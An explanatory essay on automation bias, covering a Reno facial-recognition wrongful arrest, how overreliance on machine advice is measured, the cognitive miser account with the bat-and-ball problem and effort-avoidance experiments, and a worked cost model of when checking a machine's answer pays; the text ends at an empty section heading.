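# Cognitive Miserliness and Automation Bias: Why People Accept Machine Recommendations Without Scrutiny

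## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other available evidence warrant. Psychologists first described it among pilots. It now comes up wherever a person has the final say over a computer's recommendation, as when a doctor uses a diagnostic program or a police officer reviews a face match.

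An arrest in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023 shows the main elements of automation bias. Facial recognition software at the Peppermill casino matched Jason Killinger, a UPS driver, to a man banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a Nevada driver's license with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer, Richard Jager, phoned his sergeant about the conflict, and the sergeant told him to make the arrest and use fingerprints to establish the man's identity. Jager suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the state's motor vehicle department. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino Arrest* quotes a body-camera recording in which Jager remarks that the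 software "says it's a 100% match". No face-matching system can justify that figure, because such systems only estimate probabilities. Fingerprints taken after the arrest showed that Killinger was not the banned man.

Killinger sued. According to his amended complaint, Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, because a match of this kind needed corroboration and there was none. A federal judge has ruled that Jager has qualified immunity (protection from personal liability) for the arrest itself, but that Killinger may sue the city. According to Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, the city's liability depends on how it trained its officers.

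This may well be automation bias, but Jager also compared the photographs himself and found the two men "strikingly similar", so he might have made the same arrest if a guard had pointed Killinger out. Collecting more cases does not do much to settle this. Killinger is on the ACLU of Georgia's list of *more than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, but such a list leaves out every match that an officer examined and rejected. Separating the machine's influence from the officer's own judgment requires an experiment and carefully defined terms.

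### The terms

The concept comes from aviation research of the 1990s. Airlines and regulators had been automating cockpits to reduce human error, and the psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that the new aids were also causing errors. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a gauge drifts into the red, no alert sounds, and the crew does not notice. A commission error, such as the Reno arrest, is acting on a machine's wrong recommendation. A pilot makes one by shutting down a healthy engine because a display reports a fire.

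Mosier and Skitka defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as a shortcut in place of vigilant information seeking. This definition includes a cause, one close to the idea that people are cognitive misers, who by default take the least effortful way to an answer. A definition based on the weight people give to automated advice leaves the cause open, which is better for studying the cause. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) likewise defines the bias as over-reliance on an automated system, without specifying a cause.

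An operator is complacent when they stop watching a system closely because it has always worked. This leads most directly to omission errors. Researchers disagree about whether complacency is separate from automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, finds the literature still divided and uses the two terms interchangeably. The distinction still has some practical use. A pilot who never looks at a gauge makes the same mistake as one who sees that it conflicts with the computer and follows the computer anyway, but a more visible gauge would help only the first. Jager knew about the license, so inattention does not explain what happened in Reno.

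Overreliance is following a machine's recommendation when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting a recommendation when it is right. Human-factors researchers also use the terms misuse and disuse, with roughly the same meanings. These terms describe outcomes and don't imply that the person was unreasonable. For example, a doctor might follow a program that is right 99 times in 100, on a case where nothing else in the record points the other way. If the program is wrong this time, she has overrelied, but she has not shown automation bias, because she gave the program the weight its accuracy justified.

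### What opacity can mean

A common claim is that people accept more from a machine when it is opaque, meaning that they cannot see or follow how it reached its output. Opacity covers at least three different situations.

A model's workings may be hidden because its owner keeps them secret, even if the model is only a formula with four terms. In the Reno case, Biometric Update notes that the public does not even know which company supplied the casino's software.

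A model may also be too complex to follow even when everything about it is public. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave pathologists a neural network that finds and classifies cells in tissue images. The paper names the network's architecture, training data and many of its settings. A pathologist who read all of that would still have no practical way to trace how millions of numerical weights turned an image into a percentage of tumor cells.

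Some recommendations arrive without an explanation, even when the rule behind them is simple. A hospital might compute a risk score by adding up points for age, blood pressure and smoking, which any nurse could check on paper, but show only the words "high risk" on the screen. In this literature, an explanation is anything that appears with an output to account for it, whether or not it reflects how the machine produced the output. A complex model can therefore come with an explanation without becoming any simpler. The pathologists' screen, for example, marked the cells that the network had detected and displayed prototypes, which are example images meant to illustrate the network's reasoning.

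Confusing these kinds of opacity leads to bad inferences. If an experimenter removes the explanation from a screen and acceptance rises, the result is evidence about unexplained recommendations but reveals very little about the effects of trade secrets or complexity. The remedies also differ, since disclosure by the owner doesn't help a user who can't understand it. It is also unclear whether opacity should raise or lower acceptance. Romeo and Conti report that complexity undermines trust because users struggle to understand what the system is doing. If that were always true, people would accept fewer recommendations from complex systems.

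### Why a high acceptance rate does not show bias

The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations, right or wrong, that a person follows. Organizations can read it directly from a log. A rate near 100% doesn't prove that nobody is checking, because a sensible user of an accurate machine will also accept nearly everything. In one of Skitka's cockpit-simulator experiments, students with an aid that was right 94% of the time followed most of its few wrong directives, even though their gauges contradicted those directives, and still outscored students who had no aid.

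Ana and Ben each receive the same 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. Ana accepts all 100, while Ben rejects 20. Ben's accuracy depends on which recommendations he rejects.

| Pattern | Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | Right advice rejected (underreliance) | Total errors |
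|---|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ben's 20 rejections include all 10 wrong recommendations | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben's 20 rejections include 5 wrong recommendations | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Ben rejects 20 at random (average result) | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Ben's 20 rejections all fall on right recommendations | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Ben cannot make fewer errors than Ana, although his acceptance rate of 80% makes him look more critical. A user who rejects R recommendations, k of them wrong, makes 10 − k errors by accepting wrong recommendations and R − k by rejecting correct ones, for a total of 10 + R − 2k. This is lower than Ana's 10 only when 2k > R, meaning more than half of the rejected recommendations are wrong. Ben rejects 20, and only 10 recommendations are wrong, so he can at best match Ana. If he had rejected only the 10 wrong ones, he would have made no errors and had an acceptance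 rate of 90%.

The table counts every error equally, which is also a choice. Following wrong advice might do five times as much damage as rejecting right advice, for example if the wrong advice sends sick patients home. In that case, Ana's errors do 50 units of damage. Ben's do only 10 if he catches all the wrong recommendations, but 58 if he rejects recommendations at random, so random rejection still does more damage than accepting everything.

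Measuring automation bias therefore requires the acceptance rate for wrong advice, separate from the rate for right advice. Even then, Ana's ten errors are evidence of bias only if she could see something that should have changed her mind, such as a license with another name on it. If she had only the machine's advice to go on, accepting all of it was her best policy.

### Agreeing with advice and changing because of it

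In the simplest experiment, each participant sees a case and a recommendation together, and researchers record only the final answer. Suppose Ana and a colleague, Carl, each agree with ten wrong recommendations. Ana would have made eight of those mistakes on her own, so the machine changed two of her answers. Carl would have got nine of the ten right on his own, so the machine changed nine of his. Because their final answers are identical, a researcher who has only those answers will count ten cases of overreliance for each.

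A comparison group that works without the machine helps researchers estimate how many errors the machine causes. If people are randomly assigned, and 30% of those without the machine get a case wrong compared with 50% of those who see wrong advice, the advice accounts for the extra 20 percentage points. Omission errors involve no recommendation to accept, so researchers have to compare how often people miss the same events with and without the aid. These comparisons give an average effect and do not identify which individuals erred because of the machine.

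The alternative is to record each person's answer before the advice and again after it. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, wait two weeks, and estimate again with the network's prediction on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing. In 560 aided assessments, the experts switched to the network's side of the threshold 67 times. In 29 of these, the expert had been wrong and the network was right. In the other 38, the expert had been right and switched to a wrong prediction, which researchers call accepting a negative consultation. The 38 exclude cases in which the expert was already wrong and the network agreed.

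The paper reports automation bias in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. The 560 include every case where the network was right and could not have misled anyone, as well as those where the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the network was wrong. But some of the switches are probably noise. An expert who wrote 27% in the first round might write 23% two weeks later even without the network's help, and the experiment had no group that did the task twice unaided.

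The result also depends on how answers are scored. The switches did slightly more harm than good when judged by the 25% line, but the experts improved with the network when judged by distance from the true percentage. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.55 percentage points to 11.74.

For numerical answers, the same design gives the size of the change, usually as the weight of advice:

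weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has moved half the distance to the prediction, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it completely. When the first estimate already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and appropriately gives no result, because agreement alone doesn't show whether the advice influenced the person.

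Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always falls between 0 and 1 and found an average of 0.51, compared with the roughly 0.3 that they cite as typical when people take outside advice. This doesn't prove bias either, because moving halfway toward an adviser's estimate is close to the best one can do when the adviser is independent and about as accurate as oneself. It is more worrying that the experts' estimates also shifted toward the network's when its predictions were poor, though less strongly.

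Before-and-after experiments ask people for an answer before showing them the machine's recommendation, which makes them think about the case first. Designers sometimes require this step deliberately as a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. When the recommendation is on the screen from the start, as it often is at work, people may rely on it more than these experiments suggest.

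Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would accept from a person, and it leads to underreliance. Romeo and Conti treat it as the counterpart of automation bias and attribute both to trust that does not match what the system can do. The pathologists seldom crossed the 25% line on the network's advice, whether it was right or wrong, but this does not establish algorithm aversion, because people also discount advice from other people. A test for aversion has to present the same advice once as a person's and once as a machine's, and compare how people respond.

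## The cognitive miser account of human reasoning

Comparing people's answers with and without a machine can show that they follow wrong advice, but not why. One explanation, the cognitive miser account, is that people avoid mental effort by default, and checking a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. Psychologists developed this account to explain mistakes people make on their own, and its meaning has shifted over the decades.

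### From limited capacity to avoided effort

Economists in the 1950s usually modeled a decision-maker as someone who compares every option and picks the best. In papers published in 1955 and 1956, Herbert Simon objected that nobody has the time, knowledge or computing power for this. In his alternative, known as bounded rationality, a person searches only until they find an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it. Simon's theory concerns the limits on thinking, so it applies even to a seller who is willing to think hard.

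The idea that people dislike mental effort has a separate history, which Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) recount in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed, with physical work in mind, that an organism gradually learns to choose the less laborious of two equally rewarding actions. Gordon Allport applied the idea to prejudice in 1954, arguing that people overgeneralize because it takes less effort, and that they dislike effort except where their interest is most intense.

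Shelley Taylor described people as "cognitive misers" in 1981, and she and Susan Fiske popularized the term in their 1984 textbook *Social Cognition*. They were arguing against an older view of people as naive scientists who explain each other's behavior by weighing evidence. Fiske and Taylor held that people take shortcuts whenever they can because their mental capacity is limited. But the word "miser" implies that people have capacity they are unwilling to use, which is a different claim. The difference matters for machine advice because unwilling users need a reason to check a recommendation, and a reason is not enough for users who lack the capacity to check it and need help.

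In 2002 Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed that many of these shortcuts work by attribute substitution. A person who faces a hard question answers an easier, related one, usually without noticing. Someone who wants to know how dangerous flying is may instead judge how easily a plane crash comes to mind. This helps explain why people who take a shortcut often feel that they have answered the original question.

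### The bat-and-ball problem

The standard illustration is a short arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The task is to find the price of the ball.

Most people think of 10 cents. On Kahneman and Frederick's account, they replace "the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball" with the simpler "the bat costs $1.00", and subtract that from the total. A quick check exposes the mistake. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Writing b for the price of the ball in dollars gives the right answer:

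b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10

2b = 0.10

b = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. For any total T and difference D, the right answer is (T − D)/2 and the tempting one is T − D, which is twice as large.

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) gives several reasons to believe that 10 cents comes to mind first, even for many people who go on to solve the problem. Some participants crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 cents next to it, but none did the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents estimated that 92% of people would get the problem right, while those who answered 5 cents estimated 62%, presumably because they had noticed the tempting wrong answer.

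Frederick also compared it with a problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same, (37 − 13)/2 = 12, yet people get this one right far more often. Subtracting 13 from 37 takes some work, so no answer comes to mind immediately and people have to think about the question.

Frederick combined the bat-and-ball problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). In one, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covers half the lake. The answer is day 47, though many people answer 24. Of 3,428 people who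 took the test, most of them university students, 33% solved none of the problems and 17% solved all three.

### Stanovich's three minds and three ways to fail

Many psychologists divide thinking into two types. Type 1 processes run automatically, as when someone recognizes a face. Type 2 processes need working memory, the small mental store in which people hold and manipulate information. In the version that Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend, Type 1 processes supply a default answer and Type 2 processes sometimes change it. Kahneman popularized the names System 1 and System 2 for much the same division.

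Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, later divided Type 2 thinking into the algorithmic mind and the reflective mind. He called the Type 1 processes the autonomous mind. The algorithmic mind is a person's capacity to reason, including the ability to set a tempting answer aside while working out another. The reflective mind consists of the person's goals and thinking habits, which determine whether they use that capacity. On the bat-and-ball problem, the autonomous mind produces the answer of 10 cents. If the reflective mind prompts a second look, the algorithmic mind does the algebra.

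The algebra is part of what Stanovich calls mindware, the knowledge and rules a person has learned. Stanovich argues in *Overcoming Miserly Processing* that rational thinking requires a person to detect that a first answer needs scrutiny, to override it, and to have the mindware to find a better one. Someone who answers 10 cents may never have noticed that the problem needed thought, may have felt some doubt but not bothered to pursue it, or may have tried and not known how to turn the words into an equation. Stanovich attributes errors either to miserliness, which covers the first two cases, or to problems with mindware, which covers the third. The two causes overlap somewhat, because knowledge also helps people notice errors. A person who has never learned to test an answer by putting it back into the problem may not suspect that 10 cents is wrong.

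All of these people write down the same answer, so an experimenter has to change the conditions to tell them apart. A hint that 10 cents is wrong should help those who hadn't noticed, if they can do the arithmetic. Payment for right answers should help those who had doubts but didn't bother to act on them, although it may also lead others to double-check. Neither will help someone who can't set up the equation. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems of this kind, some with a chatbot available. Without the chatbot, people solved 64% of the problems when they earned money for right answers and received feedback after each answer, compared with 42% otherwise. Motivation therefore seems to account for a good part of the failures, though the feedback may have helped in other ways.

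Some errors fit none of these categories well. Meyer and Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mainly on the bat-and-ball problem, and found that people often kept the wrong answer even when induced to reflect further. Many did so even when faced with simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Meyer told CUHK Business School that initial conclusions can be "very sticky", even when people reach them with very little thought. Saving effort doesn't explain this well, since somebody else had already done the arithmetic. If people hold on to a machine's answer in the same way, showing them contrary evidence may not be enough to change their minds.

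Stanovich's division also explains how an intelligent person can be a miser. People taking intelligence tests are told to do their best, so the tests measure how well the algorithmic mind works at full effort. They are a much weaker measure of how often a person makes that effort unprompted, which depends on the reflective mind. Frederick's results are partly consistent with this. About half the students at MIT missed at least one of the three problems, and 20% at Harvard missed all of them. But ability matters too. At the University of Toledo, 64% scored zero, compared with 7% at MIT, and Frederick presents the CRT as a measure of one type of cognitive ability.

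Intelligent people can also go wrong through bad mindware. *A Taxonomy of Bias*, a summary of Stanovich's ideas, cites a survey of a Canadian club of Mensa, the high-IQ society, which found that 44% of members believed in astrology. Thinking harder would not necessarily help them, because they might use the effort to cast horoscopes more carefully.

### Evidence that people avoid mental effort

Wrong answers on the CRT are only indirect evidence of effort avoidance. Kool and colleagues knew of no direct test of effort avoidance, though they noted that researchers had long used it to explain behavior. They therefore designed the demand selection task, in which people repeatedly choose between an easier and a harder course of action with the same reward.

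In the first experiment, 43 participants saw two decks of cards on a screen and chose a card from one of them 500 times. Each card showed a number in blue or purple. If the number was blue, participants had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck, the color matched that of the previous card 90% of the time, so participants could usually repeat the same judgment. In the other deck, it matched only 10% of the time, so they usually had to switch. Switching requires more mental control and slows people down. Nobody told the participants about this difference between the decks.

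Participants chose the easier deck 68% of the time on average, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one. They had little reason to think this would let them leave early, because the instructions said the task would last an hour whatever their pace. Avoiding mistakes does not explain the preference either, since 14 participants made errors at a higher rate on the easier deck and still chose it 80% of the time. The preference also did not depend on awareness, since the 12 people who denied having noticed any difference during the task chose the easier deck 71% of the time.

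Kool and colleagues found similar preferences with other tasks. In one experiment, 16 participants chose between subtraction problems with and without carrying a digit, and they picked the easier kind 73% of the time. Only seven had a statistically significant preference individually, all for the easier problems. In another experiment, participants won a game by either filling a board or clearing it, and a sudden change sometimes made the opposite goal quicker to reach. They stuck with the slower goal 43% of the time after such a change, but picked the slower goal only 34% of the time at the start of a game. They seem to have accepted a longer game to avoid switching, though repeating one set of responses may also have primed them to continue.

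Results from later experiments vary. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports that 811 people chose the low-demand option 65% of the time, close to the original figure. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, where the harder option required judgments of quantity, the figure was 87%. But *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* accounted for differences in skill and found that people were fairly indifferent between two options of similar difficulty, with some preferring the harder one.

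In a passage from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, Kahneman made the stronger claim that many people apparently find mental effort at least mildly unpleasant and "avoid it as much as possible". The experiments support the first half of this claim better than the second. Participants who had noticed the difference between the decks and wanted to avoid as much effort as possible would have chosen the easier one nearly every time, but in most of these experiments people chose the harder one about a third of the time. People appear to weigh the unpleasantness of effort against other things, including curiosity and boredom.

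The relationship between ability and effort avoidance is also unsettled. Kool and colleagues found that, among 19 people, those who were slowed more by switching tended to avoid it more later (a correlation of 0.54), which suggests that people avoid what they find hard. Yet in the much larger study of 811 participants, people with higher IQs avoided demand slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). That supports Stanovich's view that intelligent people can be misers. But according to *Is it cognitive effort you measure?*, some participants detect the difference between the options, and there is some evidence that detecting it increases avoidance. More intelligent participants may therefore avoid demand more simply because they work out sooner which deck is easier.

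### What need for cognition and the CRT measure

To test whether cognitive misers are more likely to follow a machine's recommendations, researchers need a way to identify them. One common measure is the Need for Cognition Scale, a questionnaire that John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced in 1982. It measures how much people seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, for example whether they prefer complex problems to simple ones. But people may describe themselves inaccurately or choose answers that make them look thoughtful.

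The CRT avoids this problem by recording what people do. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* treats the 10-cent answer as typical miserly behavior: people give the first response that comes to mind without realizing that it can't be right. The two measures are related, but a person who loves puzzles can still answer 10 cents.

CRT problems also require arithmetic, so a low score may reflect poor numeracy. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, used people's answers to score reflection and numeric ability separately. Someone who answers 20 cents, for instance, has resisted the tempting answer but miscalculated. Sinayev and Peters concluded that numeric ability, rather than reflection, explained why the test predicts good decisions.

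Numeracy can't fully explain CRT scores. The banana-and-bagel problem needs the same algebra as the bat-and-ball problem, yet people do much better on it. Frederick also observed that nearly everyone who avoids answering 10 cents gets the right answer, which suggests that few people who attempt the calculation get it wrong. Still, a correlation between low CRT scores and following wrong advice would not prove that cognitive misers overrely on machines, because the low scorers may have been unable to check the advice. To rule this out, a study would need to measure numeracy as well, or use a task in which checking requires no arithmetic.

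### A machine's answer as the default

In this account, a machine's recommendation is a ready answer that takes the place of the user's own reasoning. In the bat-and-ball problem, the intuitive answer is 10 cents, and a person either accepts it or thinks further. A user has the same choice when a machine supplies the answer.

A machine can also provide a ready answer when intuition has none. Frederick contrasts the bat-and-ball problem with finding the square root of 19,163. No number comes to mind, so a person without a calculator has to work it out or give up. With a calculator, getting 138.43 takes a person no more effort than thinking of 10 cents. Machines therefore greatly increase the number of questions on which a person can be a cognitive miser.

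The same kinds of failure also occur with machine recommendations. A nurse may see "high risk" on her screen for a patient whose chart points the other way. She may not realize there is anything to check. She may have doubts but not open the chart, or she may read it carefully without knowing what the results mean. Only the last failure comes from a lack of knowledge, so it is the only one that further medical training would directly address.

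If effort avoidance explains acceptance, people should accept more wrong recommendations when checking takes more work, and fewer when a mistake would have consequences for them. People with a low need for cognition should accept more of them than others do. Opacity should increase acceptance to the extent that it makes checking harder, since a user who can't follow the machine's reasoning may have to redo the task. Opacity should make little difference when the user can check the output directly, for instance by comparing a suggested address with an envelope.

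### Whether cognitive surrender is something new

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School, argue that generative AI has led to a kind of behavior that the miser account does not capture. In what they call cognitive surrender, people adopt a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own judgment. They describe AI as a "System 3", which operates outside the brain and can supplement or replace both intuition and deliberation.

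In their view, surrender goes beyond the ordinary tendency to save effort, because the person no longer constructs an answer. They also distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone deliberately hands over a particular task, as with a calculator, and still reasons about the result. They use "automation bias" for specific errors and "surrender" for a broader disposition to depend on the machine.

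The contrast with miserliness depends on a narrow reading of the term. Cognitive misers accept the answer that takes the least effort, and the theory doesn't require them to produce it themselves. A student who copies a neighbor's homework hasn't constructed an answer either, and saving effort is enough to explain the copying.

Offloading involves continued reasoning and surrender does not, but Shaw and Nave measured them by participants' answers. When a participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they counted following it as surrender and overriding it with a correct answer as offloading. Surrender measured this way is the same as overreliance. It includes people who examined the chatbot's explanation carefully and missed the mistake. It also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, and there may have been many of them, because the chatbot's wrong answers were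 the tempting ones that people often give unaided.

Shaw and Nave suggest using feedback to tell surrender from a simple rule of thumb such as "the chatbot is usually right". Feedback after every problem should weaken people's reliance on that rule once the chatbot starts making mistakes. Feedback combined with payment made people follow fewer wrong answers, but many still followed them, which Shaw and Nave interpret as persistent surrender. This result is also consistent with the miser account, because some people may not think a bonus of 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer is worth the effort. Participants could also use the chatbot on only six problems each, so they had little opportunity to learn how reliable it was.

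They also expect people who surrender to be overconfident when wrong. That doesn't distinguish the theories either, since Frederick's participants who answered 10 cents also underestimated the problem's difficulty.

A sharper test would have participants work out an answer and write it down before seeing the machine's. Keeping their own answer would then take no further effort, so a cognitive miser would have no reason to switch. If people still abandoned correct answers without looking into the disagreement, effort avoidance could not easily explain it. Shaw and Nave collected only one answer per problem, so their data cannot show whether this happens. The pathologists who estimated tumor cells did sometimes switch from a right answer to a wrong one, but two weeks had passed, and they had to make the estimate again. Even a clear result would not show whether people had surrendered their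 judgment or just believed that the machine was more accurate. So far, the concept of surrender describes a pattern but has not added a prediction that distinguishes it from miserliness in an experiment.

### Objections to the account

Fiske and Taylor themselves came to see the miser account as too simple. They and other social psychologists, including Arie Kruglanski, proposed that people are "motivated tacticians", who choose between quick and careful thinking according to their goals. The same person may buy toothpaste without thinking and spend weeks choosing a car. Defenders of the miser account can accept this by saying that people save mental effort unless a decision matters enough to them. Kool and colleagues found that demand avoidance responds to incentives, and Kool and Botvinick (2014) cite research indicating that people robustly exert mental control only when they have a relevant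 incentive. But with this qualification, the account predicts little about a particular user until someone has measured how much the decision matters to that user.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to treating shortcuts as a defect. In 1996 he and Daniel Goldstein tested a rule for judging which of two cities is larger. The rule uses only the most informative clue that distinguishes them, such as whether one has a top-division soccer team. It did at least as well as statistical methods that combined all the clues. Kool and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts can also appeal to people because they are fast or accurate, so someone who uses one may have no particular aversion to effort. Stanovich can agree that shortcuts usually work while insisting that people need to recognize the situations in which they fail. The CRT consists entirely of such situations, so low scores on it do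 not show that people reason badly in general.

Other critics doubt that thinking comes in two types. Features that supposedly go together, such as being fast, unconscious and effortless, often occur separately. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, gave people 100 problems of this kind and recorded both a first, intuitive response and a later, considered one. When people learned to avoid the error, the right answer was as likely to come from immediate insight as from deliberation. Evans and Stanovich reply to such criticism that speed is only a typical feature of Type 1 thinking, and that Type 2 is defined by its need for working memory. The basic miser account does not depend on either side's theory. It requires only that some thinking takes effort that people prefer to avoid, and the demand selection task tests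 this without assuming two types. Stanovich's three minds are more vulnerable to the criticism, because they subdivide the disputed types.

The account can also become circular. If the only evidence that people are misers is that they accept advice, calling them misers redescribes the behavior without explaining it. Demand selection experiments partly avoid this problem because the experimenter decides in advance which option is harder and can confirm it from response times. *Prefrontal cortex, cognitive control, and the registration of decision costs* (McGuire and Botvinick, 2010) adds brain imaging evidence linking the registration of these costs to the lateral prefrontal cortex.

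Neither kind of evidence shows that the effort of checking leads people to accept a machine's advice. To show that, researchers have to vary this effort, or measure it separately, and see whether acceptance changes with it. They also need to decide beforehand what would count against the account. Stanovich extends miserliness to people who do reason but start from the most readily available description of a problem and never consider another. By that definition, even the Reno officer's theory about an accomplice at the motor vehicle department could count as miserly, because Jager put thought into it but used that thought to defend the match. An account that covers both too little thinking and misdirected thinking is very hard to refute.

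### Other reasons for accepting a recommendation

People may follow a machine for reasons that have little to do with effort. They may see it as an authority that knows better than they do, or expect it, or whoever told them to use it, to take the blame if things go wrong. They may also prefer not to know that it is wrong, because finding an error would mean having an awkward conversation or losing a result they wanted. Psychologists call this motivated avoidance of information.

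These explanations lead to different predictions about when people will stop following wrong advice. The table applies to users who can recognize the error if they look at the evidence.

| Reason for accepting | If checking becomes effortless | If the same advice seems to come from a less expert source | If the user alone will take the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding effort | Fewer errors accepted | Little change | Fewer, if the penalty outweighs the effort |
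| Authority of the machine | Little change | Fewer errors accepted | Little change |
| Shifting responsibility | Little change | Little change, if the source can still take the blame | Fewer errors accepted |
| Avoiding unwelcome information | Little change, because users decline to look | Little change | Fewer, if the penalty outweighs the discomfort |

Several of these explanations can apply at once. A user who considers the machine an authority will also see less point in checking it, so trust and effort avoidance can reinforce each other. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, trust in AI was a stronger predictor than need for cognition of how much people's accuracy depended on the chatbot, which suggests that authority plays a substantial part.

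Making users responsible for errors is a poor way to tell the explanations apart, because it may reduce acceptance under most of them. Recording whether users open the evidence and what they do next can help. People avoiding effort will tend to leave it unopened when opening it takes work, while people avoiding bad news will leave it unopened even when opening it takes no work. Someone who wants to shift responsibility may read the evidence, see that it conflicts with the machine's recommendation, and follow the recommendation anyway, preferably with a supervisor's approval. Jager's phone call to his sergeant resembles this more than a reluctance to think, though he may also have called because he did not know what to do.

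## When checking a machine's answer is worth the effort

A person who accepts a machine's answer without checking it may be avoiding effort, or may have correctly judged that checking isn't worth the effort. A small illustrative model, with invented numbers, helps to tell these apart.

Dina, a customs broker, uses a program that proposes a tariff code for each shipment. The program is wrong with probability p. A check costs c in working time and catches a wrong code with probability d. A wrong code that gets through costs L in fines and corrections. Assume for now that Dina never rejects a right code, and that correcting a wrong one costs nothing once she has caught it. A check then saves L only when the code is wrong and she notices, so on average it pays when

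p × d × L > c

If p = 0.05, d = 0.8, L = $100 and c = $3, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 = $4. That is $1 more than it costs, so Dina should check.

The program shows the customs rule behind each code, which helps her spot mistakes. Suppose an update removes this display and her checks then catch only half the wrong codes. The average check now saves $2.50 but still costs $3, so she should stop checking. Although each check takes as long as before, opacity has raised the cost of catching one error, c/(p × d), from $75 to $120, which is more than the $100 an error costs. Opacity could also make each check slower. Even if d stayed at 0.8, she should stop checking if c rose above $4.

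### How opacity changes acceptance

Of every 100 codes, 5 are wrong. Before the update, Dina catches 4 of the wrong ones and accepts the other 96 codes. Afterwards she accepts all 100, including the 4 wrong ones she would have caught before. Had she kept checking, she would have accepted 97.5 on average, because weaker checks let more errors through. So opacity can raise acceptance a little even among people who never stop checking.

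Real checks also produce false alarms. Suppose Dina's checks reject 10% of right codes, or 9.5 of every 100 codes she sees. Before the update, she accepts 85.5 right codes and 1 wrong one, an acceptance rate of 86.5%. When she stops checking, the rate rises to 100%, and 9.5 of the 13.5 extra codes she accepts are right.

The cost of a false alarm now determines whether she should have been checking at all. If rejecting a correct code costs F, the average check before the update gains $4 − 0.095F, which is more than $3 only when F is below about $10.50. If F is higher, she would have done better to accept every code from the start.

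Opacity can also lower acceptance. Emil, a colleague, believes that the program is wrong 30% of the time, though its true error rate is 5%. Either broker can ignore the program and classify a shipment by hand, which costs $20 and always gives the right code. A caught error now costs $20 as well, since somebody has to classify that shipment by hand. Leaving false alarms aside again, these are the average costs per shipment as each broker sees them:

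| Broker and program | Accept unchecked | Check first | Classify by hand | Codes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina, rule shown | $5.00 | $4.80 | $20.00 | 96% |
| Dina, rule hidden | $5.00 | $6.00 | $20.00 | 100% |
| Emil, rule shown | $30.00 | $13.80 | $20.00 | 96% |
| Emil, rule hidden | $30.00 | $21.00 | $20.00 | 0% |

When the rule is visible, Emil checks each code and accepts nearly all of them. When it is hidden, checking no longer protects him enough from a program he distrusts, so he rejects all its codes and does the work himself. The same update leads Dina to accept every code. Because Emil no longer looks at the program's answers, he doesn't find out that he is wrong about it.

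Fok and Weld (2023) describe the same choice in *In Search of Verifiability*, using a program that reports whether a maze has a way out. If the program doesn't show a path, a person has to solve the maze, trust the program blindly or disregard it. The effect of opacity on acceptance therefore depends on what people already believed about the machine, and an average over people like Dina and Emil could be near zero even if opacity changed everyone's behavior.

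### Why better machines get fewer checks

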